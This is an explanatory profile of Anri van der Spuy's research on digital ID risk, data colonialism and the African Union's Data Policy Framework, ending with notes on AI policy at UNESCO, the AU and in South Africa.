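Van der Spuy has always seen potential benefits as well as harms in digital ID. In an LSE blog post about the ten-country study, Van der Spuy applied a running app's slogan to digital ID: "risk is the dancing partner of reward". The idea becomes a definition in "Debugging Development", a framework by Van der Spuy, Jamie Fuller, Alison Gillwald and Araba Sey, published by Research ICT Africa in November 2024. The framework is meant for any digital project with a development aim and was first applied to digital ID.

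Research ICT Africa's *Debugging development* defines a risk as any uncertain outcome, good or bad, of trying to achieve something that people value. Managing risk therefore means both preventing threats and looking for additional benefits. By the paper's standard, an outcome harms development to the extent that it sets back a human right, and benefits development to the extent that it protects or advances one.

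A user of the framework starts from the project's development goal, looks for threats and opportunities, and judges each by its effect on rights. A 2025 follow-up on climate projects, described in Research ICT Africa's *Reinterpreting risk at the Data for Policy conference* (2025), was also meant to map the parties involved and assign responsibility for each risk. Assigning responsibility is the obvious remedy for organised irresponsibility, but naming a ministry won't achieve much if nobody can make it act. Judging risks by their effect on rights would have helped in Nigeria, where the assessment covered privacy but overlooked exclusion. People also have rights to health and social security, so an assessor who checked each right would have found the gap hard to miss.

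Research ICT Africa's main example is Aadhaar. The system unintentionally cut some of India's poorest people off from food rations, and it later helped the authorities deliver Covid-19 vaccines. Under the framework, the lost rations set back the right to food and the vaccinations advanced the right to health. An assessor would have missed part of this by looking only for harm, and might have by looking only at what the government hoped the system would do.

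The claim that Aadhaar helped with vaccinations does not establish how many people would have gone without a vaccine if India had used another form of ID. The people who gained may also differ from those who lost, and benefits to others do not make up for a family's missing rations. A list of threats and opportunities therefore needs to record who would experience each of them.

Using an ID system for vaccination counts as an opportunity in the Indian example but as mission creep in the Ugandan one. The two can be reconciled, because Uganda's ministry proposed to refuse vaccines to people without an ID. An ID that speeds up vaccination is a benefit if people without one can still get the vaccine. But an assessor has to know such details before deciding whether a new use is a threat or an opportunity.

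### Three definitions of risk

RIA says its definition goes against the usual meaning of "risk" in digital policy. The EU AI Act has a typical definition, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, which combines the probability of harm with its severity and doesn't include good outcomes.

The broader meaning is standard among professional risk managers, however. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international standard ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under a note to the definition, reproduced on the EU railway agency's page *Risk*, the effect can be positive, negative or both. "Debugging Development" thus differs mainly in what it measures risk against. RIA uses the rights of the people affected, while an organisation that follows ISO 31000 uses objectives, which are often its own.

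Suppose a ministry starts paying pensions through a digital ID. Of 1,000 pensioners, 900 get their money sooner and 100 can no longer get it. Under a definition like the AI Act's, only the possible harm to the 100 counts as risk. Under ISO's, what counts as risk depends on the ministry's objectives, and if the main one is to cut spending, cutting off 100 pensioners might even look like a good result. Under RIA's, both groups count, and the 100 have lost something they had a right to.

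The narrow definition suits the AI Act, which places duties on companies. A company shouldn't be able to make a dangerous product look less risky by pointing out that it is useful. A law can also take account of benefits without calling them risks. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* explains how the principle of proportionality, along with precaution, shapes the controls the Act requires.

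In support of the broader definition, RIA points out that people speak hopefully of "taking a risk", and that the word may come from an Arabic term for wealth or good fortune. Neither is much of a reason to adopt a definition for policy. RIA's better argument is that the same technology produces both good and bad outcomes, so studying them together will help people understand each. In 2025 it added that a separate tool for opportunities could become clumsy.

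If officials can list hoped-for benefits in a risk assessment, they may use them to excuse the threats. RIA says that there has been plenty of optimism about digital technology and much less attention to its harms. But Van der Spuy's thesis found that the benefits of digital projects were as poorly defined as the risks. A ministry that had to state exactly what a contact-tracing app would achieve, and for whom, might find it harder to justify the app.

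RIA replies that threats and opportunities need not have equal weight, and that it is probably wiser to spend more on guarding against threats than on producing extra benefits. This is sensible advice about where to put effort, but RIA doesn't specify how much more a threat should count. The advice is therefore less helpful to an official deciding whether to launch a system that would speed up payments for many people and cut off a few. A simple rule would be that nobody may lose access to an essential service, whatever the benefits to others. The 2021 recommendation to keep a non-digital alternative comes close to such a rule.

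### When rights conflict

RIA chose human rights as the standard partly because people with very different moral and political views can agree on them. Human rights also cover much more than economic gain, which fits the African theories of development that RIA wants to promote. But people who agree on a list of rights may still disagree about which should take priority when two conflict.

Digital ID often produces such conflicts. To pay a pension, the state has to know who the pensioner is, and everything it learns reduces the pensioner's privacy. Gabriella Razzano, who wrote the South African case study for the ten-country project, argued that people whom the state had long ignored might reasonably care more about being visible to it than about privacy. A strict defender of privacy could therefore oppose a system that the people concerned want.

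Under human rights law, an intrusion on privacy must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary for it, and be proportionate to it. The 2021 study applied this test, which is easy to use when the data isn't needed. A pension office doesn't need to know a person's eye colour or clan, for example, so a government can stop asking about them without losing any benefit. Fingerprints are harder to judge. They may prevent fraud and so protect the money for other pensioners, but they also expose people to surveillance and exclude those whose prints have worn away, so two careful people could apply the test and disagree.

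Courts have also enforced some rights more strongly than others. Jamaica's Supreme Court found a planned digital ID system unconstitutional because compulsory registration violated the right to privacy. Judges in several countries have recognised the risk of exclusion and sometimes ordered alternatives for people without an ID. But when OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper* reviewed these cases in connection with a legal challenge in Uganda, no court had yet struck down a system for excluding people. A ministry guided by past judgments would therefore worry about privacy first, even though losing a pension may harm an 80-year-old more.

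## What does the work say about AI and data policy in African states?

Van der Spuy has written little about AI itself, and no AI readiness report (an assessment of how prepared a country is to use and govern AI) appears to name Van der Spuy as an author. Research ICT Africa (RIA), where Van der Spuy is a senior associate, now publishes a good deal on AI, including August 2026 policy briefs on AI-enabled surveillance and on procurement that shuts small African firms out of AI markets. Van der Spuy's position there is no reason to credit Van der Spuy with this work.

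Van der Spuy (2016) made an early mention of AI in *Who will be invited to the fourth industrial revolution?*, a blog post from January, when the World Economic Forum had chosen the "fourth industrial revolution" as the theme of its Davos meeting. AI appears once, in a list of uncertainties that the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, had recognised. The rest of the post is about internet access. More than four billion people were reportedly still offline, and Van der Spuy argued that connecting them would not be enough. Drawing on a World Bank report, Van der Spuy wrote that people also need skills, protection of their rights online and accountable institutions, and added that the speed and cost of broadband, the language of online content and the kind of device people use matter too.

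The post's example of inadequate access is Free Basics, a Facebook programme that let people use Facebook's services and some other sites for free but excluded several competitors. Critics in India called it "poor Internet for poor people". A similar argument could apply to an AI system that works badly in a user's language, but Van der Spuy did not make it in 2016.

### Data colonialism

By 2020 Van der Spuy was also asking what people give up when they go online. In a three-part series for an LSE blog, Van der Spuy interviewed Nick Couldry of LSE and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York about their 2019 book, *The Costs of Connection*, which introduces the idea of "data colonialism". Couldry and Mejias argue that historical colonialism seized territory, resources and the bodies of workers, and that companies now take control of human life by extracting data from it for profit.

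Many critics of technology companies object to "surveillance capitalism", in which companies offer free services and closely monitor their users. Couldry told van der Spuy (2020), in *Colonising ourselves?*, that most of these critics assume "the rest of capitalism is fine". Couldry thinks data extraction has become the default model for the whole economy, and that China deserves as much attention as Silicon Valley.

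The comparison with colonialism has limits. Mejias said in the interview with van der Spuy that data colonialism involves no brutal physical violence or racialised slavery, but that it has the same function as historical colonialism, which is to dispossess people. This is open to question, because a company that copies someone's data doesn't take it away the way a settler takes a field. People lose control over how others use the data and any share in the profits, and the analogy is more convincing for those losses than for the data itself.

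Van der Spuy's own analysis is in the second part of the series, on South Africa. About 46% of South Africans were offline at the time, and mobile data was expensive even by African standards. In 2016 a social media campaign, #DataMustFall, demanded lower prices. Many people credit it with prompting an official inquiry into the data market, which recommended relief in December 2019.

In *Towards a different kind of #DataMustFall?*, Van der Spuy (2020) considered lower data prices arguably a step in the right direction but not enough for digital equality. Cheaper data might bring vulnerable people online without preparing them for profiling and discrimination. Van der Spuy also criticised South Africa's enthusiasm for a fourth industrial revolution when many of its people lacked basic internet access, which was part of the third.

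The article warns of a possible harm but has no figures on how often new users suffer it, and it doesn't compare that harm with the disadvantages of staying offline. Couldry said that the data colonialism argument was "at no point against basic connectivity". When Van der Spuy asked whether people without internet access might escape the problem, Mejias answered that they are harmed too, for instance when a dam that powers a data centre damages their environment or when subsidies for foreign companies use up money for healthcare. If Mejias is right, keeping people offline would do little to protect them, which strengthens the case for connecting them with better safeguards.

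The series also discusses paying people for their data as a possible remedy. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had proposed this and suggested that a small family could earn about $20,000 a year. Van der Spuy asked whether data from a family in the Global South would fetch the same price as data from one in the North. Mejias objected that payment would make extraction seem normal without ending it.

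Mejias had suggested that countries in the Global South nationalise data and charge companies such as Google and Facebook for using it. When Van der Spuy asked if this was feasible, Mejias said it had begun as a thought exercise and was unlikely to happen soon, but that a tax on the companies was easy to imagine. He also said that most policymakers answer to power and money before people, which is a serious problem for the proposal because they would control the nationalised data or spend the tax. States can also misuse data they already hold, as Tanzania's ID agency did when it gave dozens of companies access to its database without the required paperwork.

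### Distrust in the North, hope in the South

In June 2021 Van der Spuy spoke about data sovereignty at a roundtable of the Africa Data Leadership Initiative, a network for African policymakers, consumer advocates and companies. Data sovereignty is broadly the idea that countries should control their own data. According to Research ICT Africa's *Anri van der Spuy on technologies of risk and more* (2021), Van der Spuy described a "data disconnect" in which people in the Global North had become cynical about data collection, as terms like "data colonialism" and "surveillance capitalism" suggest, while the Global South was more optimistic and focused on using data for development.

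South Africa's data price campaign fits this description, because its supporters wanted more internet use and did not campaign against data collection. But the division is too simple, since African researchers in the ten-country digital ID study, which Van der Spuy was finishing around the same time, were highly critical of data collection. The optimism may be more common among governments and donors than among the people whose data they collect.

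Van der Spuy's second point was about a "digital inequality paradox", in which greater use of digital technology and data increases inequality. This can happen even if nobody loses access. For example, when a government moves a service online, people with good connections save time and everyone else falls further behind. Policymakers who count only new users would miss this.

### The African Union's Data Policy Framework

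In February 2022, eight months after the talk, the Executive Council of the African Union (AU) endorsed the AU Data Policy Framework. In it, the AU calls data a "strategic asset" and wants it to flow freely and securely across the continent. The AU also recognises the paradox, warning that without direct policy intervention, the uneven distribution of opportunities and harms will get worse within and between countries.

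The Framework is guidance, and each state has to turn it into national policy. The AU asks states to pass laws on personal data and set up independent, well-funded authorities to enforce them. Organisations that handle personal data should have a legitimate basis for it, collect only what they need, state the purpose and keep the data secure. Governments should obey these rules too. The AU also asks states to share public data in standard formats, let people move their data from one provider to another, and get their data, competition and sector regulators to work together. States that haven't ratified the AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data should do so.

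Reliable electricity, broadband and data centres are expensive. The AU accepts that states will build them at different speeds, but says that states can make regulators independent and consult the public whatever their technical or economic capacity. That is fair as far as money is concerned, but an independent regulator may still be a political threat to a government that uses personal data to watch its opponents.

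The AU also recommends robust digital ID systems as part of the infrastructure for a data economy. The safeguards it proposes would address some of the failures that Van der Spuy and colleagues found a year earlier, such as agencies in Rwanda and Lesotho that regulated their own ID databases. AI is a small part of the main recommendations. The AU recommends that states promote research on it, along with big data, quantum computing and blockchain, and that regional bodies support infrastructure that can host it.

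### Who wrote the Framework, and who trains officials to use it?

The AU thanks Research ICT Africa (RIA) and Germany's GIZ for financial and technical support with the Framework. It also names many individual contributors from other organisations, but not Van der Spuy. According to the author notes in Daily Maverick's *Anri van der Spuy, Jamie Fuller and Alison Gillwald*, Gillwald, RIA's executive director, gave the AU Commission technical assistance on the Framework. There is therefore no good reason to call Van der Spuy one of the Framework's authors.

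Van der Spuy's documented role came later, as a digital policy adviser to DataCipation, which helps states apply the Framework. GIZ runs DataCipation for Germany's development ministry, with additional funding from the European Union. GIZ's *Harmonised and Inclusive Digital and Data Policies in Africa*, dated May 2024, lists a budget of €41.3 million and a planned end date of July 2026. LSE describes the advisory role as current, which may no longer be true.

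DataCipation supports the drafting of national and regional data policies and trains the people who will apply them. In July 2023 it funded a three-day course in Addis Ababa for three regional organisations covering East, West and southern Africa. Research ICT Africa (RIA)'s *AU regional economic community capacity building on Data Policy Framework* describes how participants practised using an implementation plan and a tool for assessing their own capacity. Van der Spuy is not among the four trainers RIA names.

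The training expanded in 2025 through CIPESA, a Uganda-based organisation that works on technology policy. Nanfuka writes in *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance in African Countries* that the training reached judges of the East African Court of Justice in March and members of the regional legislature in April. The court's president, Nestor Kayobera, said judges who didn't follow digital developments might be unable to handle cases about data. More than 50 regulators and policymakers from southern Africa attended a course in September. In June 2026, data protection officials from seven countries spent five days in Nairobi learning how Kenya enforces its law, according to GIZ's *From Policy to Practice*.

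Judges and regulators are sensible audiences, since a data law achieves little if they can't apply it. But the organisers report who attended and what they discussed, which measures results no better than attendance at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) does. Better evidence would be what the regulators did afterwards, such as how many complaints they resolved or whether they ruled against their own governments.

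### How far have states applied it?

The Gambia was the first country to turn the Framework into a national policy, according to Research ICT Africa's *Built with Gambians, for Gambians*. The country validated the policy on 3 July 2025, almost three and a half years after the AU's endorsement. Lesotho followed in October, after more than 60 people from government, civil society, universities and business reviewed a draft at a workshop. Mozambique held its final validation workshop in December, according to GIZ's *The Strategic Leap of Unifying Data Governance Frameworks in Africa*. Liberia was still preparing a policy and expected to finish it in early 2026.

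Validation means that officials and other groups approve a text, often at a workshop. It doesn't by itself create a law, a budget or a regulator. At least three of the AU's 55 member states had reached this early stage by the end of 2025. RIA led the work in The Gambia, so its enthusiasm about the result is partly about its own project.

Some of the continental rules were also still in draft in the first week of December 2025, when experts met in Addis Ababa to review those on sharing data, moving it across borders and opening public data. The AU aims to create a secure single digital market by 2030, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AU Advances Continental Data Governance Frameworks to Accelerate Digital Single Market* (2025). That leaves little time for states that have yet to write a national policy.

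Van der Spuy has co-written a working paper on the Framework with D. Karunda and D. Orr, *From Norms to Governance*, whose subtitle refers to "negotiating data governance in Africa". LSE lists it as forthcoming, and no published version appears to exist. If it is published, readers should know that Van der Spuy has advised a programme that promotes the Framework, since such an adviser may know a lot about the negotiations but is less free to call them a failure.

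### The farming platform

Van der Spuy's most useful recent example for AI policy comes from a paper about climate projects, "Risk and Inequality in Africa's Data-Driven Green Transitions", by Jamie Fuller of Research ICT Africa (RIA) and Van der Spuy. Giest and Klievink (2025) list the paper in *Data for Policy 2025 (DfP’25)*. Fuller presented it in The Hague in June 2025 and described one of its concerns in a post for RIA.

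The example is a platform that uses satellite and sensor data to advise farmers. A government promotes it as a way to cope with climate change, but relies on a foreign company to manage the infrastructure and the data. The platform may give poor advice because its data is biased, or small farmers may be unable to use it. Fuller says that responsibility can easily be spread so widely that nobody answers for the harm, which Beck called organised irresponsibility.

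Suppose that most of the data comes from large, irrigated farms, and the platform's advice leads a farmer who depends on rain to plant too early, so the crop fails. The ministry can say that it chose a reputable supplier, and the supplier can say that it only offered advice, which the farmer was free to ignore. A donor that paid for the project may have met its target for the number of farmers registered. All of this could be true, but the farmer has still lost a season's income and would struggle to prove that the advice was to blame, because crops fail for many other reasons.

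Farmers without a suitable phone get none of the platform's advice, good or bad. If the ministry pays for the platform by employing fewer people to visit farms, these farmers also lose the help they used to have.

Fuller's example is hypothetical and names no country or company, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how common it is. Fuller and Van der Spuy planned to apply their framework to real African cases using After Access, RIA's nationally representative surveys of how people use digital services, which can help identify who is likely to be left out. Testing whether the farming advice works would also require comparing the harvests of farmers who followed it with those of similar farmers who did not.

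The AU's approach would solve only part of this problem. A data protection authority could act if the company misused farmers' personal details. But satellite images and soil readings are often not personal data, and bad planting advice is not a breach of privacy. Farmers would need other protection, such as a contract between the ministry and the company setting out who checks the advice, who hears complaints and who pays for losses.

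Fuller's post doesn't mention AI, but it is fairly safe to infer that the example applies if an AI model produces the advice, because the ministry, the company and the farmer would be in the same positions. The developer of the underlying model might be a fourth party, and the ministry might find it harder to learn why the advice was wrong. But an AI system that could answer spoken questions in local languages might help farmers who can't use a written service, a possibility that van der Spuy's definition of risk would also include.

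### AI policy at UNESCO, the AU and in South Africa

Other people wrote the UNESCO reports that deal directly with AI. Hu, Neupane, Lucia Flores Echaiz, Prateek Sibal and Macarena Rivera Lam used the four ROAM principles as headings for judging AI in *Steering AI and advanced ICTs for knowledge societies* (2019). In 2022 a working group led by the heads of UNESCO and Nokia published the Broadband Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Competencies for Civil Servants*. Tommaso Balbo Di Vinadio, Colin van Noordt, Carlos Vargas Alvarez del Castillo and Renata Avila wrote it. They grouped the skills officials need into planning and design, data use and governance, and management, each with basic, medium and advanced levels and additional material on AI. They also advised governments to check whether training offered by companies would tie them to one supplier, which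 would be good advice for the ministry buying a farming platform too.

The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, to be carried out from 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD's *AU Data Policy Framework*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 but withdrew it 16 days later, after at least 10% of its academic references were found to be fictitious.
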